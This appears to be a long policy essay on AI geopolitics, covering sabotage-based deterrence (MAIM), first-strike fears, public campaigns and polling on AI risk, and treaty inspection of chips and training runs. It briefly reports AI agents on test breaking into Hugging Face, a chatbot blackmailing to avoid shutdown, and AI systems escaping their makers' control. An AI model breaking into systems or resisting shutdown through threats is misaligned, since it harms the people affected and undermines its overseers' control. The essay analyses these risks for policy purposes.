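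Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even if a state kept racing. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn how aggressive it was. If the rivals reserved their worst sabotage for the most dangerous methods, the state might choose safer ones.

The point about safer methods is the best answer to Rehman and his colleagues. A state that could keep an ordinary AI industry by avoiding fully automated research would have something to lose if it began that research. But the threat would have to cover that industry as well as the forbidden project.

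Threatening wider attacks would raise the loss further, which lowers the required chance in the table to 10%. MIRI warns that this would turn a threat to make one project fail into a much more dangerous threat to punish a whole country. The wider threat would also be harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China thought that attacking an American data centre carried even a 1% risk of nuclear war, China, rather than the United States, might be deterred.

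### Seeing the project and drawing the line

AI development gives rival governments no signal of danger as obvious as incoming missiles. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed serious enough to justify an attack. A rival could count data centres from a distance and still not know what the models inside could do.

MIRI adds that even developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, so an inspection during training might miss its most dangerous abilities. And a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it.

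Automated AI research is therefore a difficult threshold to use. MIRI considers it very late, because a recursion might move too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If the gap proved shorter, states could agree on an earlier threshold.

They also argue that a threshold doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how severe, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. As with the long nuclear peace, deterrence may not be the reason. Rivals may have had no wish to attack the grid outside a war, whereas they would have a much stronger motive to build superintelligence.

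Another problem is that secret sabotage makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. That is true when what deters a state is the fear that its project will fail. But they also want states to begin with mild sabotage as a warning, which is useful only if the victim knows who sent it and why. Otherwise, the victim might blame an accident or the wrong country.

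Better information would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspection. MIRI calls this circular, because a state has to know what its rival is doing before it can make a precise threat, but inspection would provide that knowledge only after the threat had worked. The state could instead threaten something easier to find, such as all large data centres, but this would again create a danger of wider attacks.

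### Should data centres be easy to attack?

Nuclear deterrence is safer when missiles are hidden in submarines, whereas MAIM works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think these projects are easy to damage, because large data centres are hard to hide, most laboratories have poor security and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation.

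Companies have good reasons to improve their security anyway, since the weaknesses that allow sabotage also let criminals and spies steal their models. The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work) explains that if projects became very hard to damage through cyberattacks and other sabotage, this could leave only the threat of missile strikes. A government would lose the forms of escalation that look safest and would have to choose between a major attack and doing nothing.

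Researchers at RAND have therefore proposed almost the opposite of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

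Resilience should reduce the temptation to attack, as submarines did, but it would also protect a reckless project. Which approach is safer depends on whether the greater danger is an attack on AI projects or what the projects might produce. Mazarr's combination of resilience with mutual restraint at least addresses both dangers, provided each side can tell whether the other is showing restraint.

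### How much would the winner gain?

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that winning the race could be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even a state with superintelligence could not safely invade a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack.

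To escape this danger, the leading state would need to either destroy all its opponent's nuclear forces at once or build a nearly perfect defence. In a disarming attack, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. However intelligent the AI system that designed the plan, a leader would have little basis for trusting the system's estimate of success.

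The weaker state could also respond by using decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks or delivering weapons without missiles. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he thinks the country might then have worse problems than nuclear weapons.

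If Fearon is right, the gain from winning is smaller than the racers suppose. With a gain of 10 units and a loss of 50, a 17% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter a racer. But a rival would also have less reason to attempt sabotage and risk a war. MAIM therefore works best if leaders fear being dominated much more than they want to dominate, which may not be true of ambitious leaders.

Fearon's argument about untested attacks is convincing and gives both governments a good reason not to panic, but they might panic anyway. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher (not the John Mueller who thought nuclear weapons irrelevant), points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it expected a rival to gain a decisive weapon, even if that weapon was impossible. Fearon also thinks that smaller improvements in AI could provoke a costly arms race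 or make each side more afraid of a first strike during a crisis.

### The danger that the weaker side strikes first

The historian Niall Ferguson fears that the country behind in the AI race might attack first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares America's lead in AI with its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected others to match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson argued in June 2026 that until then China had reason to fear an American cyberattack and might consider "getting its retaliation in first".

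Ferguson thinks China would most likely move against Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. It might not have to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to resist by force. Success would give China the chips it lacks, and Ferguson doubts that the United States would destroy the factories its own lead depends on.

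American policy gives China some grounds for concern. The US government has declared global AI dominance a national aim. In May 2026 Anthropic urged policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It said stronger export restrictions could give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Ferguson thinks the US government shows less self-restraint now than it did under Truman, and he wants the United States and China to negotiate limits.

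The history of the American nuclear monopoly does not fit his warning very well. The calls for preventive war came from Americans, who were ahead, and the Soviet Union did not attack. China is much better protected than the Soviet Union was in 1946, because it already has nuclear weapons.

China's position could be worse than Stalin's in one important respect. Stalin could expect to catch up within a few years, but a leader who believed that a recursion would make the American lead permanent would have no reason to wait. Ellsberg's critical risk helps show how this could matter. Suppose China would lose 100 units under American dominance and 60 by launching an attack that reliably prevented it. China would prefer to attack only if it thought dominance was more than 60% likely. If covert sabotage were just as effective and China would lose only 10 units by it, the threshold would fall to 10%.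 Real sabotage would be less reliable, but Karl Mueller warns that attacks that would do the attacker little harm can be tempting even when they have little chance of success.

Mueller suggests that instead of attacking, China might let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then steal or copy the results and try to use them better. In that case, China would want American research to continue. This difference from nuclear weapons may reduce the danger, since a state that can copy the leader's model has less reason to destroy it. Tighter American security would weaken this restraint by making copying harder.

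Researchers disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which each side is unsure what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, in effect argues that speed itself is the problem, because companies and governments neglect safety when they hurry. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which is hard to expect from rivals who believe the winner will dominate the loser.

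### A threat that an AI system might ignore

These threats could persuade a government not to start a dangerous project, but they would not restrain an AI system that had escaped its makers' control. A government wants to protect its cities and stay in power. Nobody knows what an escaped system would want, so nobody knows what threat would matter to it, and its makers could not promise anything on its behalf. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not control the officers on the submarine B-59 in October 1962 either, but those officers had their own lives to lose. Other countries could try to shut down an escaped system, but copies might already be running elsewhere.

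Fear of losing control could still restrain governments before they built such a system. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion would alarm even a state's allies, because the result could threaten them too. Under the deterrence condition, if a state would lose 10,000 units by losing control and gain 100 by succeeding, a risk of about 1% is enough to make the project a bad bet. No rival has to detect the project or carry out a threat, because the danger comes from the project itself.

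A state that stops alone, however, is still exposed to its rival's project. If each of two projects independently has a 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10%. One state can reduce this to 5% by stopping, but it then also risks being dominated if its rival succeeds. The danger from these projects disappears only if both states stop. Fear of losing control is therefore a much better reason for joint restraint than for stopping alone.

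Leaders would also have to share that fear. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the bomb from spreading. They think a similar bargain over AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Stafford and colleagues, also reviewed by Hatz, use a mathematical model of a technology race to show that closely matched competitors can be especially dangerous. In their model, safety research can even increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

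## Films, warnings and public pressure over AI

Fear of losing control of AI would restrain governments more if leaders on both sides shared it. Some campaigners hope a frightened public can lead them to share it, and their model is the nuclear films of the 1980s. Their most prominent attempt so far is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. In it the co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks researchers, critics and company heads what kind of world his child will grow up in.

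Tristan Harris, who appears in *The AI Doc*, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of technology. In the podcast *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, he said *The Day After* had shown that a film can "nudge the world in a different direction", and he hoped the new film could do the same. His view of the earlier film is generous, because it left viewers' policy views unchanged and mainly strengthened an aim Reagan already had. The two films also reached the public in very different ways.

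| | *The Day After* | *The AI Doc* |
|---|---|---|
| Release | One network broadcast in November 1983 | 786 American cinemas from March 2026, then streaming |
| Audience | About 100 million in one night | Roughly 100,000 in American cinemas |
| Form | Drama about families in Kansas and Missouri | Documentary drawing on more than 40 interviews |
| Danger | Nuclear war | Many dangers, from lost jobs to extinction, alongside possible benefits |

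### One night against several months

*The AI Doc* took a total of $1,271,825 at the box office, about half of it in its opening weekend, according to The Numbers. At $12 a ticket, the total gives an estimated cinema audience of about 106,000 people, or one for every thousand who watched *The Day After*. Cinemas sold only about 70 tickets each over the opening weekend.

Many more people may have seen the film at home. It reached Netflix by September, and the Center for Humane Technology put the film's potential audience at "hundreds of millions of people" in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026).

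Harris hoped the film would create common knowledge, meaning that people would learn about AI and also know that others had learned the same things. The 1983 broadcast created common knowledge almost automatically, because a hundred million people watched one channel on one night. Even a large streaming audience would lack it, because people would watch alone over several months. One journalist who saw *The AI Doc* by himself told the producers he had wished for somebody to talk to afterwards.

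The message is also harder to act on. Daniel Kwan, one of the producers, said that nuclear war has one basic worst case for a film to show, whereas "you could make a million movies" about AI. In the film, Roher first meets people who expect disaster, then people who expect AI to cure diseases, and finally the heads of three leading companies, who do not reassure him. The producers wanted both optimists and pessimists to recognise their own views, partly to keep the subject from dividing Americans by party. Kwan hoped viewers would leave certain only that the present path is wrong.

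*The Day After* did not recommend a policy either, but the Freeze movement already had a simple one that viewers could support. The Center for Humane Technology's web page for viewers of the documentary *The AI Doc* offers seven principles and a movement to join.

### Reviews

Most critics liked the film, and Apple TV's page for *The AI Doc* lists a score of 86%. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* mentions "a bit of whiplash" as the film moves between people who expect utopia and people who expect extinction.

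Others objected to the choice between those two extremes. The linguist Emily Bender gave Roher an interview and regretted the result. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, call the film a vehicle for hype "of the doomer-booster variety", because both camps assume that AI is about to become enormously powerful. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* criticizes Roher for absorbing the panic about AI instead of investigating it.

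Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* reports that a panel of the college's professors went further after a screening in May, agreeing that the film amplifies hype and anxiety that help AI companies attract investment and contracts. This is plausible, since a technology that could end the world also sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. But political groups with money from Meta and OpenAI attack the people who spread such fears, so at least some in the industry seem to think the fears are bad for business.

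Nobody appears to have surveyed viewers of *The AI Doc* before and after they watched it, as researchers did for *The Day After* in 1983, so claims about its effect on opinion are guesses for now.

### Paid videos and open letters

Campaigners spent most of the past decade trying to persuade governments, universities and AI companies. They now also pay people with large online audiences, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in California supported creators who agreed to devote 60% of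 their output to AI's effects on society.

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), proposed measuring the value of AI safety videos by the minutes people watch per dollar spent, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* replies that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. I think this is right, because tens of millions of Americans watched *The Day After* to the end, but only about 1,000 called ABC.

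Scientists have also issued public statements about AI, as Linus Pauling and his colleagues did about nuclear tests. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A later letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to MIRI, which supports a ban, more than 100,000 people have signed the letter, including the two most cited living AI researchers. By comparison, 32 million Japanese signed the petition against nuclear weapons after the Lucky Dragon accident.

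Some campaigners think only fiction can reach enough people. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* proposes a film that begins with the clumsy chatbots of 2025 and shows the world's destruction only in its last few minutes, so that the audience feels how quickly exponential growth can overtake them. One reader replied that two thrillers about dangerous AI were already in production, so Hollywood might pay for such a film without campaigners' help.

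### Changing minds for an afternoon

Brief exposure to warnings about AI seems to make people more worried. *Paper summary*, an online account of an experiment with 500 people, reports that news articles and videos raised participants' average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they had become more concerned. But he asked only afterwards whether the text had changed their minds, and people who have just read a warning may guess what answer the researcher wants. He also had no comparison group, and 20 of the readers were his friends and relatives.

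In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent loss of human power, if companies went largely unhindered, at 50.5% before and 56.9% after.

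Estimates rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than most AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The speaker also helped write the study. Even so, the result fits Fiske's explanation of why *The Day After* changed so few minds, since people with settled views have less reason to change them. An experiment with AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), likewise found only a slight, inconclusive shift after they read articles about AI safety.

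None of these experiments shows whether the worry lasts or leads people to do anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages might move people to act, using a sample of 1,063. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while warnings about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and his colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

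They think *The Day After* avoided this last problem because many people in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Those memories may well explain why Americans feared nuclear war, but Americans already feared it before the film. The memories therefore explain the decades of nuclear protest better than they explain the film's effect.

Internet searches also support their emphasis on harm close to home. Search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that involved chatbots. Strontium-90 in milk had alarmed parents in much the same way.

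### Many worried voters, few who make it a priority

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without naming AI.

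Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority. About two-thirds of those who made it a priority did not expect extinction, so they presumably had other worries, such as jobs. Europeans also seem to rank the issue low. In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, four of them European, and found that the public considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

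Poll results on extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. Wilson cites one poll in which 22% of Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and another in which 44% thought it somewhat or very likely. The 27% in Jain's poll is therefore not evidence that fear is rising or falling.

Support for regulation is broader. The Inquirer reports that surveys show most Americans favour government rules for AI, and in a 2023 poll 70% of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. In the summer of 2026 Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups with conservatives and liberals. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), both groups supported six specific measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems,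 compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted particular rules.

If that is true of voters generally, campaigners may be able to win people's agreement without frightening them, but they still need people to care enough about the issue to vote on it. Trippenbach and his colleagues point out that lobbyists and officials largely decide what happens on issues the public gives low priority.

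### What public pressure has achieved

Public pressure over AI has had the most success locally. Residents have blocked some proposed data centres, usually over electricity, water, noise or the loss of farmland. Several states have passed AI laws, including a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Members of Congress have introduced bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, Congress came close in 2025 to preventing many AI regulations for a decade.

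Fear of catastrophe probably explains little of the local opposition to data centres, since opponents may have no opinion about superintelligence. A company that loses one site can often build on another, much as nuclear testing moved underground after the test ban of 1963. Local opposition could still slow AI development if it spread widely enough to limit the supply of compute.

The campaign has also provoked organised opposition, including the groups with money from Meta and OpenAI. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has started his own political fund and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for AI's unpopularity. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit promoting fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the debate and drawn attention away from civil rights.

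### Was the Hugging Face break-in like fallout?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Jain's poll ended a month earlier, so it does not measure voters' reaction to the break-in.

The Engagious focus groups offer some evidence. In late July, the firm told participants that the heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophe. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. By the second round in mid-August, the full extent of the break-in had come out, and Engagious described that instead of the executives' warnings. Participants found catastrophic risks much more believable, and many were horrified.

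The comparison is imperfect because the groups were small and Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script, partly by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Its stated aim was to find a convincing case for safety rules. Still, the finding makes sense, since a real event counters the objection that the danger is speculative.

Most participants had not heard of the break-in until Engagious told them about it. By contrast, the Castle Bravo test of 1954 caused a national outcry in Japan within months. Fallout was also an easier cause for protest than the break-in. It reached families through their food, every new test added to it, and the obvious remedy was to stop testing. The agents broke into a technology company, and few people outside the industry could see any effect on their own lives.

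The break-in had not affected public opinion as fallout did, at least by August. It gave campaigners a better argument, but they still had to tell people about it. Repeating Jain's poll would be a good test of whether that has changed. The share who make AI a priority, 6% in that poll, would matter more than the 27% who expect extinction.

### Fear of the machine and fear of the rival

Fear has also made arms races worse. In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and fear of losing that race drove many scientists to join the Manhattan Project. Germany never came close to building one. The Americans kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and dropped the bombs on Japan.

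After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that the Soviets were also far ahead in long-range missiles. Kennedy campaigned against this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961 American intelligence had found that the United States was ahead, but Kennedy still carried out a large build-up. The resulting imbalance was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

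A campaign that convinces people AI is immensely powerful could have the same effect, because they may decide their own country must get it first. In the Engagious groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China gaining control of advanced chips, and some of the men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked.

Fear can also fade. Wilson complained that extinction had mostly dropped out of the news within two years of the 2023 statement. The extra attention to nuclear war had likewise faded within weeks of *The Day After*. People can also end up fearing the wrong danger. The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and then 10 million people watched it. Videos that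 attract viewers with the most frightening detail will not reliably teach them which risks are most likely.

A few people may also turn to violence. After somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, industry figures blamed the campaigners' rhetoric. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had discussed Soares's book. The attack gives the movement's opponents an effective argument, even though one attack is poor evidence about a whole movement.

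Campaigners disagree about how to answer these objections. Trippenbach and his colleagues would emphasize extinction less and build support through worries people already have. That support should last longer, because people meet those problems every day. However, a public worried mainly about chatbots and children may be satisfied with a law on that subject, much as the public of 1963 was satisfied with cleaner air.

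Harris's answer is that it matters what people fear. In *The AI Doc* (2026), an October interview by Democracy Now!, he argued that the race will change once people fear a loss for everyone more than losing to a rival. The nuclear record partly supports him. Americans who feared a German bomb or Soviet missiles built more weapons, while fear of fallout and of another Cuban crisis helped produce the test ban. But both kinds of fear persisted throughout the Cold War, often in the same people, and campaigners could not choose which one a president would act on.

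Harris's condition has to hold in China as well as the United States, and American films and videos can do little about that. MIRI points out that China has repeatedly called for international agreements on AI, though a government may call for one because it is behind. A more hopeful sign was that most of the conservative men who worried that American rules would not bind China wanted an international agreement binding both countries, rather than to abandon the rules.

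## Treaties and inspection for AI

An agreement binding both the United States and China would address the fear that American rules leave China free to do as it likes. Researchers and company heads have proposed several such agreements, most of them modelled on nuclear treaties. Neither government would take the other's word on compliance, so an agreement would need inspection, and much of AI is harder to inspect than a missile. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits.

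### What the proposals would do

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) cite and reject these suggestions in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. An AI agency could set safety standards, send inspectors and help countries use the technology safely. But inspectors need rules to enforce, and the IAEA gets its rules from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the works on an "IAEA for AI" that Hatz reviewed stress the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly.

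Other proposals would control the training of the largest models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines the leading countries requiring an independent safety auditor to approve any high-risk training run in advance, which would prevent careless developers from overtaking careful ones. Daley considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every run above a set amount of computation and let each other monitor it. Both could then continue developing AI without either being taken by surprise.

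A third approach is to stop chips and advanced models from spreading. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, which Hatz reviews, is named after Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of chips to non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose "NPT+", under which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, follow rules on its use and share the benefits with other states.

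Both plans would leave the most powerful technology with a small group, which was Argentina's complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sharing the benefits is meant to make this acceptable to everyone else. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, but to keep its lead, not as part of such a bargain.

### Checking a declared training run

If the United States and China adopted Daley's version, each government would first list its advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors would then visit some of the sites and compare the chips they found with the list and with the manufacturers' sales records.

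The operators would also keep records of how they used the chips, in a form that would reveal any tampering. A joint technical body would compare these records with the declared runs. Chips might eventually use cryptography to prove how much computation they had done without revealing the model or the training method. Each country's intelligence services would look for sites missing from the list. If the evidence did not match, the joint body would ask for access. The two governments would have agreed beforehand what counted as a serious breach.

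Random checks could make it risky to submit a false list of chips. If a country declared a million chips but had secretly moved 50,000 of them, inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Those odds are far better than inspectors would have faced under a complete nuclear test ban. But if the country had moved only 1,000 chips, the same 100 checks would have less than a 10% chance of exposing it.

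A small secret stock of chips matters less at first. If a forbidden training run would take 50,000 chips 100 days, 1,000 chips would need nearly 14 years. But if better algorithms cut the computation required to an eighth, the 1,000 chips could finish in less than two years. Baker therefore suggests updating any threshold as methods improve, which would require the two governments to keep renegotiating the most important number in the treaty.

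| What a treaty might cover | How inspectors could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Compare sales records with chips at declared sites | Smuggled chips never appear on the list |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power supply, visits | The building does not reveal what the chips are doing |
| Large training runs | Protected records of chip use | Better algorithms need fewer chips |
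| Algorithms | No direct method | Researchers can carry ideas in their heads |
| Copied models | No reliable method once the files are public | Copies cost almost nothing |

Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, favour controlling chips but admit that the comparison with uranium is imperfect. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect. Publishing a trained model also lets others skip the training that inspectors would monitor, and nuclear technology has no equivalent.

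### Baker's case for optimism

Baker examined how inspectors checked three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring the bomb, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on testing. The strongest system in each group has had no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker early systems did worse, and inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones.

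This record includes only the cheating that somebody eventually discovered, so it may make inspection look more effective than it was. Still, a government would find it hard to hide a nuclear test or a deployed missile force for decades, so the absence of later surprises is fairly good evidence that few violations on that scale were missed.

Baker then compares the likely obstacles to inspecting AI with those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Governments might not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. By his rough calculations, inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as governments already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. AI inspection has no precedent, but nuclear inspection also began on a small scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency checked research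 reactors before it checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

Baker's conclusion depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. He also thought that governments cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, and so would tolerate less intrusion.

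More recent authors are less hopeful about checking the models themselves. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a permitted SS-25 from a banned SS-20. Nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting whether an AI system will do something harmful. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

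This objection doesn't defeat Baker's argument, because he proposed checking how developers use chips, not how their models will behave. But it limits what a treaty could achieve. Inspectors might confirm that a company had declared a training run but still not know how dangerous the finished model was. One of Baker's examples, a rule that training must stop once a model becomes too good at hacking, would require a test of the model that both governments trusted.

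### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators of the 1963 test ban could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left out underground tests, the one kind that required inspectors. AI negotiators could easily make a similar choice by covering the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and leaving out smaller sites and improvements made after training.

Daley takes the dispute as a broader warning that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. He cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Limiting what inspectors see leaves doubts that domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more access. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because an AI tool that is good at finding signs of cheating in a laboratory's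 records will probably also be good at working out the laboratory's secrets.

The Soviet record supports this warning and complicates one of Baker's precedents. Soviet leaders resisted inspection in 1946 and 1963, when they thought it would expose how weak they were. They accepted far more in 1987, when each superpower could survive an attack and retaliate. Gorbachev's aims were part of the reason, but it was also safer to disclose the location of a missile base when the enemy could not win by destroying it. Data centres cannot be hidden in submarines as missiles can. If the two countries are also threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, as MAIM requires, a full list of sites and the work done at each would help the saboteurs.

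Large data centres are easy to find, so a list of sites may be less sensitive than the records of how operators use them. A limit on training runs would depend on those records.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

Horowitz and Kahn think nuclear treaties are a poor starting point for AI, no matter how good inspection becomes. Their first reason is that AI has so many civilian uses that a system built to keep weapons from spreading would obstruct much harmless activity.

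They also argue that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have already moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce how many chips are needed.

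Even one old and crude atomic bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because its value depends on how good it is and how well people use it. There is no obvious point at which a country acquires it.

The usual reply is that only the most advanced systems need limits. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concluded that nuclear-style governance might suit AI that could cause broad harm, takes substantial resources to build and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Low-risk AI could have much lighter rules, like those for the internet. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

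This reply deals well with their first point, since a limit on a few enormous training runs would not affect a hospital or a translation service. It also partly answers the third, because governments can agree on a line even where no natural one exists, as they did with the missile ranges in the 1987 treaty.

The second point is harder to answer, because the most advanced AI systems become widely available so quickly. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 18 months, whereas the test-ban negotiations took nearly five years. A treaty might keep each new generation of models out of most people's hands for a while, but not indefinitely. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar point about export controls, which give a country time but leave it to decide how to use that time. A delay could still be worthwhile if the time went into safety research and better defences.

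As an alternative, Horowitz and Kahn recommend standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which help countries use a shared technology safely. That makes sense for products that companies want to sell abroad, but it offers little protection against a government secretly racing for a decisive advantage, because such a government has no reason to submit its project for approval.

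### Ferguson's détente and the problem of timing

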